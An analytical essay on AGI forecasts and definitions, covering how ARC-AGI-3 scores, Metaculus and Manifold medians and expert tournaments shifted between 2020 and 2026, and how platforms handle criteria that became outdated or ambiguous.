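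Scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how quickly the evidence can change. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that the two strongest models of spring 2026 scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Observers could reasonably have taken these scores as nearly conclusive evidence against general ability. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* still called GPT-5.6's score of 7.8% scandalous. In September Astra came close to a perfect score with the better of its two harnesses, and by 17 November ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, with the best Google and Anthropic models above 97%. The strongest single piece of evidence that AI systems were not AGI had disappeared within about six months. Its disappearance is only modest evidence for AGI, since developers had good reason to work on such puzzles once the test was famous.

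### Did the critics move the goalposts?

Chen and colleagues compare the sceptics to scientists who revise their hypothesis after each new success so that it always predicts failure just beyond what machines can now do. Musser agrees that the field redrew the line between machine and human after chess, Go and the first chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues think AGI has not arrived, but they also call it a "constantly moving goalpost".

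Part of this shift is visible in the definitions, which became more demanding. Aguirre's 2020 question required a system to do what a typical college graduate can do. In 2026, the LEAP panel had to imagine a system better than the top tenth of experts at nearly all desk work. The word "weakly" in Aguirre's title explains only part of the difference. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, or ask whether the machine has a soul.

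People who announce AGI can also be accused of moving the goalposts. *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023), a podcast episode, makes this accusation against Agüera y Arcas because he announced AGI using criteria that the systems of the time happened to meet. Brockman and Huang gave no criteria, so nobody can say whether they changed them.

Critics usually reply that the tests are only proxies, and that when a system passes one without the ability it was supposed to indicate, it is sensible to stop trusting the proxy. This is ordinary learning from evidence, and it corresponds to moving from the top row of the table above to the middle one. But the reply can become circular. If the only reason to think that narrow systems can pass a test is that a system has passed it, and critics already assume that this system is narrow, then no result could ever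 count in a system's favor. Critics need separate evidence that the system lacks the ability. They have it for the commonsense test, since T5 could pass it but could do little else. For Astra, they have to point to the practical work, the forgotten notes and the robot arm.

It also matters whether critics stated their objections before or after the result. Hofstadter warned in 2011 that brute force would beat the Winograd test, eight years before it did. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturation would not be proof of AGI, so it did not change its standard when it declined to call Astra AGI. It admits it wrongly expected that AI would need many more actions than people even when it solved the puzzles. Astra needed fewer. ARC Prize now intends to write harder tests, as it has after every earlier success, which gives some basis to the suspicion of Chen and colleagues. Its defense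 has to rest on its definition of AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Under that definition, AGI arrives when nobody can find a skill that humans can acquire and the system cannot, and the only way to look for one is to keep writing new tests.

虎嗅网 instead argues that the dispute over AGI would have stopped if it had really arrived. This is a bad argument, because people who mean different things by "AGI" can keep disagreeing whatever happens.

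A critic can best answer the charge of moving the goalposts by naming in advance what would change their mind. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage published ten very different tasks and said that an AI that completed at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. According to AGI Society, Marcus pointed to that list in September 2026 when he rejected Huang's claim.

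## What did the moving forecasts measure?

People usually quote the two Metaculus medians as the years in which forecasters expect AGI. Between 2020 and 2026 the medians moved by decades, mostly earlier but sometimes later. A median can move because AI is advancing faster or slower than forecasters expected. It can also move because a criterion turns out to be easier or harder than they thought, or because they change their minds about how the administrators will apply the wording. Those last two reasons reveal little about AI in general.

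### A steep fall and a slow rise

In early 2020, about twenty forecasters were predicting the date of the first weakly general system, and their median was 2050, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. In early spring 2022 the median was still October 2042, but it then dropped by about ten years within weeks. New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022) recorded it at November 2032 on the afternoon of 19 April and at June 2032 less than three hours later. By 19 June it had reached January 2029.

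New Savanna (2022) reports Scott Alexander's explanation that three announcements had come close together: DALL-E 2, which drew pictures from written descriptions; PaLM, a large language model from Google; and the Chinchilla research, which showed how to get more out of a given amount of computing by training on more data.

Other sources give the medians at later dates. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives them for 31 October 2022, when a large forecasting tournament closed. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026) compares those from the start of 2025 with those from January 2026. A Manifold market, which probably opened in the first half of 2023, lists 18 October 2025 as the weak median on its opening day.

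| Date of reading | Weak question (Aguirre) | Strong question (Barnett) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not yet open | The Decoder |
| Early spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 19 April 2022 | November 2032 | | New Savanna |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | | New Savanna |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | | New Savanna |
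| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| Probably 2023 | October 2025 | | Manifold |
| Start of 2025 | | July 2031 | Wiblin |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| January 2026 | | November 2033 | Wiblin |
| 26 February 2026 | | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 March 2026 | April 2028 | | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
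| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

Most of the fall in the weak median came before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023 the median moved almost 17 years earlier, and nearly 14 years of that change had happened by the end of June 2022, five months before the release. The median was 2028 in late October 2022 and had changed little, to October 2027, nine days after the release. In March 2026, when the median was April 2028, Mollick remarked that forecasters now expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT. That was about right, though "no earlier" would have been safer.

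From 2023 to June 2026 the weak date slipped from late 2025 to the middle of 2028, while language models were winning Olympiad gold and passing for human with ordinary judges. Some of this slippage comes from the passage of time alone. If a forecaster's median date passes without the event, and the forecaster has learned nothing else, their old upper quartile becomes their new median, because half of the remaining probability lies before it. In July 2026 the weak question's upper quartile was November 2029. So if September 2027 passes without the event, the median could move to a date more than two years later even if nobody became more pessimistic about AI.

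The time remaining is a better guide than the forecast date. The weak median was a little under three years away in the spring of 2023, two years away in both October 2025 and June 2026, and 14 months away in July 2026. The strong median fell from eight and a half years away to about five in February 2025, rose to more than seven and a half that October, and fell to a little over four in July 2026.

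### Progress against expectations

Forecasters' dates already account for the AI progress they expect, so their median should move only when they are surprised. The direction it moves shows whether progress was faster or slower than they expected, not how fast it was.

2025 is the clearest case. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, had raised hopes very high by the start of that year, but over the year the strong median moved to a date 28 months later. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, gave several reasons. Developers had trained the new models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and had hoped the skill would carry over to messier jobs such as booking a flight, but it mostly did not. More than two-thirds of the gain also seemed to have come from letting models think longer about each question, which costs money every time and could not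 keep growing at the same rate.

The strong date moved later during one of the fastest years of progress on record because forecasters had expected even faster progress. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that Epoch AI's index, which combines about 40 tests, had been rising two to three times as fast since September 2024 as in the two years before. He calls his earlier explanation possibly the worst-timed thing he had ever published, because just as he was finishing it, programmers found that they could hand whole projects to the newest AI agents. By July he thought that giving models longer to think had mattered less than people believed.

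Forecasters can also be surprised by abilities that AI has had for some time. In *Updating my AI timelines*, from December 2022, Barnett explained why he expected transformative AI sooner than before. He had thought that language models would struggle with long chains of reasoning, until using ChatGPT convinced him otherwise. But he attributed this to his own ignorance, because he thought the older GPT-3 could already do most of it and he had been bad at writing prompts. A commenter disagreed, having found that an earlier model gave nonsense answers half the time to a puzzle about two people throwing rocks at the same window, while ChatGPT handled such puzzles well. If Barnett was right, that part of his revision came from learning what AI could already do.

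Another of his reasons was that almost everybody else was moving to earlier dates. He tried to discount the bandwagon effect but still thought the trend worth following. A forecaster on the weak question also admitted to deferring somewhat to the community's forecast. This is sensible for any one person, but when many people do it, the median partly reflects its own earlier values, and modest news can produce a large fall. Changes in who forecasts can also move the median. The weak question had 747 forecasters by the spring of 2023 and about 1,800 by July 2026.

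### Easier tests and harder tests

The same forecaster also moved because of the question's wording. It required one system that could both handle language and play games, and the forecaster had been unsure whether researchers would bother to build one. In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that did some of each. Gato did not pass Aguirre's tests, but it removed the doubt, and the forecaster moved from 2034 to 2026. Most of that eight-year shift reflected a guess about what researchers would find worth doing, rather than how capable AI was.

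Later news about the weak criteria mostly pointed the other way. On the Manifold market about weak AGI by the end of 2025, one trader bet "no" because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement of a unified system. Another doubted that any developer would keep SAT questions out of a training run just to meet Metaculus's conditions. Both had noticed conditions that a very capable system might never meet because nobody had a reason to meet them, and neither was claiming that AI was progressing slowly. In 2026, a trader sold for a similar reason on a different Manifold market, which depends on a demanding Turing test. Somebody had to run the test, and a leading model had to pass itself off as a person, which developers now train their models not to do.

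In 2024, models met one criterion of Barnett's question by passing the average score he had set for exam questions. That should have had little effect on the forecast date, since progress was slowest on the robotics criterion.

Between October 2025 and June 2026, the median date for the weak question moved eight months later, while the median for the strong question moved four months earlier. General news about AI would normally push both in the same direction, so something specific to the weak question was probably delaying its date. Part of the difference comes from the passage of time, since eight uneventful months affect a forecast two years away more than one nearly eight years away. The most likely explanation for the rest is the long wait for someone to attempt the Atari game properly.

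In July 2026 both dates moved earlier within about a month, the weak one by nine months and the strong one by 27. The shift looks much more like a response to AI in general, or to an influx of new forecasters, than to the robot criterion. Anthropic's robot experiments, published that month, gave no reason to expect a finished model car two years sooner.

### Guessing the ruling

The wording of both questions leaves room for judgement. On the strong question, for example, the administrators decide whether a Turing test was demanding enough, so forecasters have to predict their decision as well as the event.

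Two forecasters who agreed completely about AI could have given dates many years apart because they treated the limit on SAT exams in the training data differently. A forecaster who took the limit literally had to wonder whether any large language model would ever qualify. Another could ignore it, expecting Metaculus to drop or overlook it, and Metaculus did later remove it.

Victor Li's Manifold market, which depended on the agreement of most industry experts, had the same problem. A trader asked him what would happen if nobody attempted the conversation test but some experts believed that a system would pass it. Li kept to his rule but conceded that "the majority" was vague, so later bets depended partly on how he would interpret it.

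This example uses invented numbers to show how far a forecast date can move when a forecaster expects a different ruling. The forecaster has fixed views about when AI will satisfy a lenient reading of the criteria and when it will satisfy a strict one. The last three columns combine those views, giving the lenient ruling an 80%, 50% or 20% chance.

| By the end of | Lenient reading met | Strict reading met | 80% chance of leniency | 50% chance | 20% chance |
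|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2027 | 60% | 10% | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| 2028 | 80% | 20% | 68% | 50% | 32% |
| 2029 | 90% | 30% | 78% | 60% | 42% |
| 2030 | 95% | 40% | 84% | 68% | 51% |

The median is the end of 2027 for a forecaster who expects a lenient reading of the criteria, the end of 2028 for one who is undecided and late 2030 for one who expects a strict reading. A hint from an administrator in a comment thread could therefore move the date by a year or more. Metaculus collects one probability curve from each forecaster and does not ask which reading the forecaster has in mind, so the share of the real movement that came from guesses about strictness is unknown.

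### Barnett's two dates

After conceding his bet in March 2023, Barnett gave dates for different meanings of AGI, and these had moved by very different amounts. If AGI meant scoring very highly on college exams, his median had moved over two years from about 2030 to 2025. If AGI meant something that would radically transform the human condition, his median had moved from about 2070 to 2047.

Barnett's date for radical change moved by more years than his date for the exams, but the exam date moved by more in proportion. In 2021 he put the exams about nine years away, and in 2023 he put them two years away, a drop of nearly four-fifths. The wait for radical change only halved, from about 49 years to 24. In 2023 he could honestly have given either 2025 or 2047 as his AGI date, depending on whether he meant the exams or radical change.

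He said his basic picture had not changed, and he still expected regulation, wars and other setbacks to delay the effects of impressive software. His December post uses the later date for the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%, and adds that AI could be competent, general and dangerous well before then. His single most likely year for such growth was about 2035, twelve years before his median. The median was later because he allowed for many possible delays, including a 15% chance that he was wrong about the whole subject. On its own, it made him seem less concerned about the 2030s than he was.

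Few forecasts are labelled as clearly as this one. The Metaculus questions fall somewhere between his two definitions, because they consist mostly of tests but have titles that suggest the larger event.

### Different definitions, same month

Metaculus users' forecasts in early 2026 depended heavily on which of several definitions a question used. The first two rows repeat the nearest readings for the weak and strong questions. The others come from a page that Longterm Wiki copied on 26 February. On that page, transformative AI means AI that compresses decades of scientific and technological progress into years.

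| What the question asks for | Median | Forecasters |
|---|---|---:|
| Weakly general AI | April 2028 | 1,700 |
| General AI | April 2033 | 1,800 |
| Transformative AI | May 2040 | 169 |
| World output 30% above any earlier year | October 2059 | 114 |

The dates span 31 years, in the order one would expect if forecasters paid attention to the definitions. But the questions had different groups of forecasters. The last two had at most about a tenth as many as the others, and people who seek out an economics question may well be more cautious than those who follow AGI news.

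Metaculus users also did not expect AGI, as these questions defined it, to completely transform the economy. In July 2026, their median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI was 7.4% a year. That would be extraordinary by historical standards but is far below the 30% in Barnett's stricter definition. Only 35 people had answered, so the figure is rough.

The fullest comparison of definitions within one group comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Hadshar describes. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it for four months with 80 superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier contests, and 89 experts on AI and other large risks. Its question on "advanced AI" combined parts of both Metaculus questions. A single system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions, solve the interview-level APPS problems and learn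 *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. This definition is easier than Barnett's because it replaces the model car with the Atari game, although 80,000 Hours describes it as the same one Metaculus uses.

The organisers also asked about other events, some during the tournament and some in a survey afterwards.

| Event | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| One system passes the four tests | median 2060 | median 2046 |
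| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 21% by 2050, 75% by 2100 | 46% by 2050, 85% by 2100 |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or has an effect as profound | 13% by 2070 | 25% by 2070 |
| World output in one year 15% above any earlier year | 3.8% by 2070 | 16% by 2070 |

The superforecasters thought it more likely than not that a system would pass all four tests by 2060, but gave only a 13% chance that AI could replace human labour ten years after that. Most of them must have expected a system to pass the tests well before AGI in the economic sense. In 2022 they had thus predicted the situation that later arose, though they expected it decades later than it came.

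On the day the tournament closed, Metaculus forecast 2028 for the easier weak question and 2040 for the harder strong question. The superforecasters' median for a test of intermediate difficulty was 2060. The definitions cannot explain such a gap, so it comes from who was forecasting. Some superforecasters argued that Metaculus was biased towards early dates for AI. 80,000 Hours agrees that Metaculus seems to attract people unusually interested in AI, but notes that the superforecasters had little AI expertise and that some of their forecasts about computing power had already proved wrong. The superforecasters' 90% range for advanced AI began in 2035, which now looks much too late.

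Some forecasters in the survey also contradicted themselves. The median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that output would jump by 15% in a year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that this would happen by 2100. Among all the experts, the medians were 16% and 10%. The later deadline includes the earlier one, so its probability can't be lower, and if each person had answered consistently, the medians would have been consistent too. The survey offered no reward for accuracy, and some people answered before ChatGPT came out and others after, but the inconsistency is still a reason not to read much into differences of one or even ten percentage points.

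Readers of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* noticed a similar problem in 2023. When the median forecast was 2027 for weak AGI and 2038 for strong AGI, forecasters on another Metaculus question expected the first superintelligence about ten months after weak AGI. Together, these forecasts put superintelligence about ten years before strong AGI, whose criteria include assembling a model car. One commenter attributed this to the criteria, and another replied that superintelligence should still come no earlier than general AI.

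The contradiction has since become smaller than it looks. In July 2026 the median gap was 28 months. Adding that to the weak median gives January 2030, ten months before the strong median, but medians cannot simply be added when the possible delays are lopsided. The middle half of the answers about the gap ran from eight months to almost ten years, and the long delays push the combined date back further than the short ones bring it forward. A rough calculation from the published quartiles, which treats the two waits as independent, puts superintelligence at about 2032, after general AI. The gap in the earlier forecasts was ten months, too short for this correction to resolve their contradiction.

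### Did forecasters read the criteria?

One online exchange began with a report that Metaculus forecasters expected AI to be better than humans at all relevant tasks in 2042. A reader asked how this followed from the question, since its criteria did not require that. The author had assumed that this was what AGI meant. The reader replied that the answer depended on how much forecasters followed the written criteria and how much they followed the question's "vibe", and guessed that the criteria influenced them considerably. A third person thought the platform was partly to blame, because a question's headline should match its criteria.

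Several pieces of evidence suggest that forecasters do read the criteria. The trader who bet against weak AGI because of *Montezuma's Revenge* had plainly read the list, as had the forecaster who changed their forecast after the news of Gato. The superforecasters gave very different dates for passing four tests and for replacing human labour. Metaculus users gave four definitions of AGI four different dates, in a reasonable order.

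Other evidence suggests that the title influences forecasters too, especially on the strong question. Its median was June 2036 in July 2022, July 2043 two months later, and March 2038 some time after that, though nobody had changed the criteria and robots had not become less capable. During 2025 it moved with the mood of the AI industry, for reasons that had more to do with the usefulness of language models at work than with assembling a car. A trader on Manifold's *AGI When?* remarked that the gap between Manifold and Metaculus had closed, with both at 2030 even though they defined AGI differently. The match could be a coincidence, or people on both sites could have been answering the same vague question.

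These findings are consistent with some forecasters studying the question's text and others giving their general sense of when AGI will arrive. The weak question's median seems to have followed its criteria more closely in 2025 and 2026, perhaps because a few well-known obstacles, especially the game, were easy to name. A larger share of forecasters probably answer the strong question based on its title, which matters to anyone who hopes to learn about robots from it.

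### Reading a falling date

A falling median suggests that progress was faster than forecasters had expected, or at least that the criteria were easier to meet. The evidence for faster progress is much stronger when the medians for questions with different criteria fall together, as those for the weak and strong questions did in 2022 and again in July 2026, because an easy test or an expected ruling on one question would not move the other. 80,000 Hours also reports that every group it reviewed, from company leaders to published AI researchers, had shortened its estimates in recent years. The long fall is therefore good evidence that people who follow AI had underestimated how fast it would progress.

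Past drops in the forecasts don't imply that they will keep dropping. A chart posted under *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, made with Rylan Schaeffer's code, showed the median forecast for strong AGI moving 5.5 years earlier for every year that passed. If that trend had continued, the median would have reached the current date on 9 October 2025. A version fitted only to predictions made since the start of 2022 showed the median moving 16 years earlier per year and reaching the current date on 31 October 2023. Both dates passed without a general AI system. One commenter noticed the problem at the time and read the data as a single steep correction in early 2022 followed by a nearly level stretch. Extending a trend line is also wrong in principle, because forecasters who knew that their median would drop next year should lower it now.

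A better reason to expect further surprises is that most forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. In 2025, as a member of the LEAP panel, he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. This was more optimistic than most forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. In December 2024, more than a thousand published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI disclosed an AI-generated proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months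 tended to take six to 18 months.

This is evidence that forecasters have expected AI capabilities to arrive later than they did. It is weaker evidence about the Metaculus dates, where the 2023 forecasts on the weak question were too early. Forecasters then expected a system to pass Aguirre's four tests by about the end of 2025. By that date, systems could do many things that would have astonished those forecasters, but nobody had shown one learning the game in under 100 hours.

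Someone planning around AGI would benefit from finding the question whose criteria come closest to what they care about and looking at its quartiles as well as its median. A person worried about robots and one worried about automated research will want different questions. In July 2026, the strong question's lower quartile was March 2028 and its upper quartile was October 2036.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), Alexander also expected future historians to be grateful for such charts, because they record exactly how unlikely people found an event and when they changed their minds. For example, before DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go professional Fan Hui, forecasters had given it a 30% chance of doing so. Afterwards they thought it moderately likely to beat the far stronger Lee Sedol as well, and it did.

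## How did the platforms handle questions that were nearly met?

By 2026 AI systems could do most of what Aguirre had asked for, but one of his conditions named a contest that no longer existed, and another was almost impossible to check. When a question's criteria become outdated like this, a platform can leave the question alone, clarify it, edit it, resolve it on its literal wording, cancel it, or open a better question alongside it.

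*Types of specification problems in forecasting* distinguishes ambiguous questions, where forecasters can't tell what would settle them, from misaligned ones, which measure something other than what the asker cares about. Aguirre's question had both faults. The word "reliably" in the conversation test was ambiguous. The limit of fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data was clear, but it could rule out a system that was very good at mathematics. Administrators can fix an ambiguous question by explaining its text, but they have to change the text to fix a misaligned one.

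### What each choice does to a forecaster's score

Metaculus scores a prediction for as long as it stands, and the final ruling determines the score. A late change to the criteria therefore affects predictions that people made under the old text. On a yes-or-no question, the site's baseline score is

100 × (1 + log₂ *p*),

averaged over the question's lifetime, where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to the eventual outcome. A forecaster who gave it 80% throughout earns 68 points, and one who gave it 20% loses 132.

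Suppose a question runs for ten months and asks whether an AI will pass an exam without having trained on past papers. One forecaster takes the clause about past papers literally, thinks every large model violates it, and gives 20%. Another expects the administrators to overlook the clause and gives 80%. A model that almost certainly trained on past papers then passes the exam. In the rows where the administrators drop the clause, both forecasters move to 90% on the day of the announcement.

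| What the administrators do | Literal reader | Lenient reader |
|---|---:|---:|
| Resolve "no", following the text | +68 | −132 |
| Resolve "yes" without warning | −132 | +68 |
| Drop the clause after one month, later resolve "yes" | +63 | +83 |
| Drop the clause after eight months, later resolve "yes" | −89 | +71 |
| Cancel the question | no score | no score |

Forecasters who correctly took a question's criteria literally still lose heavily if the administrators drop a clause late. Metaculus therefore says clarifications are most appropriate when a question has not been open long, when its criteria conflict, or when the new wording adds detail without substantially changing the meaning.

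Leaving the question open or opening a replacement postpones the problem, since somebody still has to settle the original question. Cancelling spares forecasters who read the criteria literally a loss, but it also takes away the reward of anyone who forecast well. On Manifold, cancelling a market also undoes its trades. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* explains that even people who bought early and sold at a profit lose that profit. It also describes how a dishonest creator could exploit the option by betting everything on aliens arriving by Christmas. If the aliens come, the creator collects. If they don't, the creator raises concerns about fairness, hoping to cancel the market and recover the stake.

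Metaculus's main reason for caution is fairness to forecasters, which matters less on the AGI questions than on a ten-month question. When a question closes early, forecasters keep only the points they have accumulated by then. Aguirre's question is scheduled to run for 180 years, so if it resolved after seven, forecasters would earn about 4% of the points they would from a full run. But a ruling on it could affect other questions. About 350 people have forecast how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligence, and cancelling the weak AGI question might leave those forecasts without a starting date.

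### Two edits and a clarification

The disappearance of the Loebner Prize was the easier problem. When a source disappears, Metaculus's general policy is to look for a functional equivalent unless the question says otherwise. Aguirre's phrase "of the type that would win" also suggested that an equivalent test would count. When the administrators said that the test must be adversarial, with reasonably well-informed judges, they clarified the question without contradicting it.

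Their reading still hurt forecasters who had assumed that fooling ordinary people would be enough, because by that standard GPT-4.5 met the criterion in 2025. But these forecasters could have looked up the contest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* looked it up in May 2023 and called it the hardest of the four tests, because it was the only one in which someone was trying to make the machine fail.

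The separate question about the medal had no such flexibility. It opened in September 2021, two years after the last contest, and asked when the silver medal would be awarded. Only five people forecast on it. Their median was July 2031, and they put about 10% on a date before 20 October 2021, less than a month after the question opened, so they don't seem to have studied the contest closely. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous on 14 March 2025. Annulment would have fitted the site's own definitions better, because it was clear what had happened to the prize and only the question's assumption had failed. The five forecasters would have received no score either way.

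The SAT clause allowed "less than ten" SAT exams in the training data, which has only one meaning, so Metaculus had to edit the question to relax it. The clause was still in the copy that Our World in Data published in March 2023, and Metaculus deleted it some time after that, probably because outsiders could not check it and almost every large language model would have broken it. For a forecaster who took the clause literally, the deletion may have mattered more than any advance in AI.

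Metaculus also dropped Barnett's minimum score for each MMLU subject, which errors in the Virology answer key had made almost impossible to reach honestly. Both edits made the questions easier, but Metaculus probably made them to remove conditions that a system could fail for reasons unrelated to its ability, not to help AI pass. It kept the Atari game and model car requirements even though they were preventing the two questions from resolving. Both test something a person can plainly see a system do.

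### After the September game run

The investor Joey Krug reported that GPT-6 Astra had played *Montezuma's Revenge*. Even if the run met every condition for the game, it could not settle Aguirre's question, because the game was one of four tests. Nobody is known to have given Astra the conversation test with informed judges, and OpenAI does not appear to have said that the model passes all four tests.

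In late July, Metaculus listed Anthony Aguirre's weak question as open. Forecasters gave about a one-in-four chance that a qualifying system would be public by 23 September 2026. The run came that month, but Metaculus seems not to have ruled on it. The weak question and Barnett's were apparently both still open in early December 2026.

If the administrators eventually accepted Astra, the answer could be September 2026 even if the ruling came a year later. They could also move the closing time back to when the outcome stopped being uncertain. Forecasters would then earn nothing for the months between then and the ruling.

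A disputed case would go to Aguirre and two AI experts of his choice. Metaculus would probably not accept that arrangement in a new question, because its guidelines now require writers to leave rulings to the administrators. Under the guidelines, the site also normally rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough to justify the work. Checking four tests on one system would take far longer. The closest equivalent to Aguirre's panel in the current rules is a Resolution Council, a named person or group that settles a question of exceptional importance.

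Aguirre, a member of the panel, wrote the question and co-founded both the site and the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI safety. Critics could doubt his neutrality whichever way he voted. But he knows best what he meant by the question, and the two experts on the panel could outvote him.

Waiting to resolve a question also leaves its forecasters without a result to learn from. By December 2024, Metaculus had stopped taking predictions on whether an AI would pass the "silver" Turing test by 2026, but it had not yet resolved the question, which had 791 forecasters.

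### Letting the creator decide

Manifold gives the creator of a market much more freedom. Its rules for moderators protect a creator's ruling that is open to interpretation but defensible, "even if poorly". Moderators may reverse a ruling when everybody agrees that it contradicts the criteria. If the creator has disappeared and the criteria are unclear, three moderators must agree unanimously on an answer, or they cancel the market.

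Victor Li's market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 depended on his own opinion and the agreement of most industry experts. Traders pointed out that it no longer depended on Metaculus's criteria. One objected that asking the industry was like asking a car salesman how good the car is. Another asked what would happen if experts agreed that weak AGI had arrived while the game in Metaculus's criteria remained unsolved. Under Li's rule, the market would resolve "yes", although anyone who had come from the Metaculus question would have expected "no".

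In March 2025, traders on Li's Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* put the chance at 29%. Li was to settle the market when it closed on 1 January 2026. His rule depended on whether a majority of experts agreed that weak AGI had arrived, so the market was mostly a forecast of what experts would say. There was no sign of such a majority, which pointed to "no". Li would judge the experts' opinions himself, and he had openly bet on "no". Under Manifold's rules, a creator who gains a lot from an ambiguous ruling gets a warning and the benefit of the doubt the first time, unless it is obviously fraud.

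Manifold's *When will there be an AGI for most tasks I care about?* resolved "yes" in November 2025, after an AI had done more than five tasks on the creator's list. The resolution relied on the creator's personal judgement, but traders knew the tasks in advance, and the creator had promised to post the AI's answers on request and to keep less than 50 mana in the market.

The result contrasts with Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, where 316 traders at one point put the chance at 5%. Both markets had "AGI" in the title and the same deadline, but the second defined AGI as a system that could in theory do any intellectual task a human can, so the two don't contradict each other. The second market relied on its creator's judgement, and after the creator deleted the account, traders had to discuss whether to borrow another market's criteria.

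A market can be resolved by a poll instead of by its creator's judgement. One Manifold market was based on a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI might match a "generally educated human" within two or three years. It was to be resolved by a week-long poll of users at the end of 2025. A trader immediately asked whether the poll would mention Amodei's narrower test, which involved talking to the model for an hour or so. The answer mattered because a chatbot can seem educated in an hour's conversation and still be unable to do an educated person's job.

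The Manifold market on whether Barnett's question is too weak combines several of these methods. Once Metaculus resolves that question, the market's creator will consider whether the winning system has some basic limitation that would keep it from running a company or developing new medicines, or merely needs more computing power. If unsure, the creator may poll a couple of AI safety researchers and settle the market at their average probability, which would pay each side in part. Traders are therefore forecasting Metaculus's ruling, the creator's reaction to it, and possibly the opinions of researchers who have not yet been named.

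Real-money markets also require such judgements. Polymarket Guide's *Bad Market Descriptions* describes a market on whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July. The rules didn't define a suit, and traders disagreed about whether any formal-looking outfit counted. According to Polymarket Guide's *Market Clarifications*, the company can clarify its rules even after someone disputes an outcome, and the token holders who vote on the outcome usually follow the clarification. Traders may therefore learn which reading of the rules applies only after they have placed their bets.

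### The letter and the spirit

The argument for settling questions by their exact wording is that forecasters agreed only to that wording. If administrators can depart from it whenever the result seems wrong, forecasters have to predict the administrators' opinions as well as AI progress. A strict rule also protects administrators from pressure, which matters when a company could advertise the ruling.

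But literal readings can produce silly results. Suppose a question asks whether the US Senate will pass a particular numbered bill, and senators copy the whole text into another bill and pass that one. The literal answer is "no", which misleads a reader who wanted to know whether the policy would become law. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* says it is not uncommon on Metaculus for a technicality to produce an answer that most people think is wrong. The commenter finds the average Manifold market far too vague, but adds that many people would not bother to write markets if they all had to be as precise as Metaculus questions.

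In the Senate example, everyone knows what the asker wanted to find out, but the spirit of Aguirre's question is not obvious. If he mainly wanted to know when one system would have the four abilities, a lenient judge could say that the leading models of late 2026 probably qualify. If he wanted to know when a machine would have the everyday competence of a graduate, the same judge might well say "no", because Astra forgets what it has learned when a task ends. An administrator who ruled on the spirit of the question would first have to decide what AGI is, and Aguirre had written the criteria so that nobody would need to do that.

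For this reason, the literal wording should decide these questions wherever it is clear. Where it is unclear, Aguirre's intention is the best available guide, and the administrators used it sensibly for the Loebner criterion. The same approach would help decide whether a model may pause the game between moves. Aguirre limited the hours of play so that a system would have to learn quickly, and pausing doesn't obviously defeat that purpose.

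Applying the criteria literally may keep the question open long after a system could pass, but the administrators could shorten that delay by asking a developer for the confident statement that Aguirre's text allows. They could also add a dated note beside the forecast chart for every change to the criteria. The chart shows the medians from early 2023 and July 2026 on the same line, even though the question's limit on SAT exams was removed between those dates.

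## How are AGI questions written now, and will the new criteria last?

Few new AGI questions use an SAT score or an Atari game as a criterion. Since 2022, question writers have mostly set harder tests, asked whether AI can do paid work, or let a panel decide.

### Two hours with experts

In July 2022, Barnett posted a Metaculus question to replace his 2020 one. Its criterion is a long, informed, adversarial Turing test among AI experts. The test lasts at least two hours, and the human participants must do their best to prove that they are human. Metaculus's administrators decide whether a published test was well designed and honestly run.

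To pass, the AI must be ranked as more human than at least a fifth of the people by at least half the judges. Suppose ten judges each rank the AI and five people from most to least human. A fifth of five is one, so a judge counts in the AI's favour if they rank it above any one person. If five judges rank it last and five rank it second to last, it passes, even though all ten found it less human than four of the five people. If six judges rank it last, it fails.

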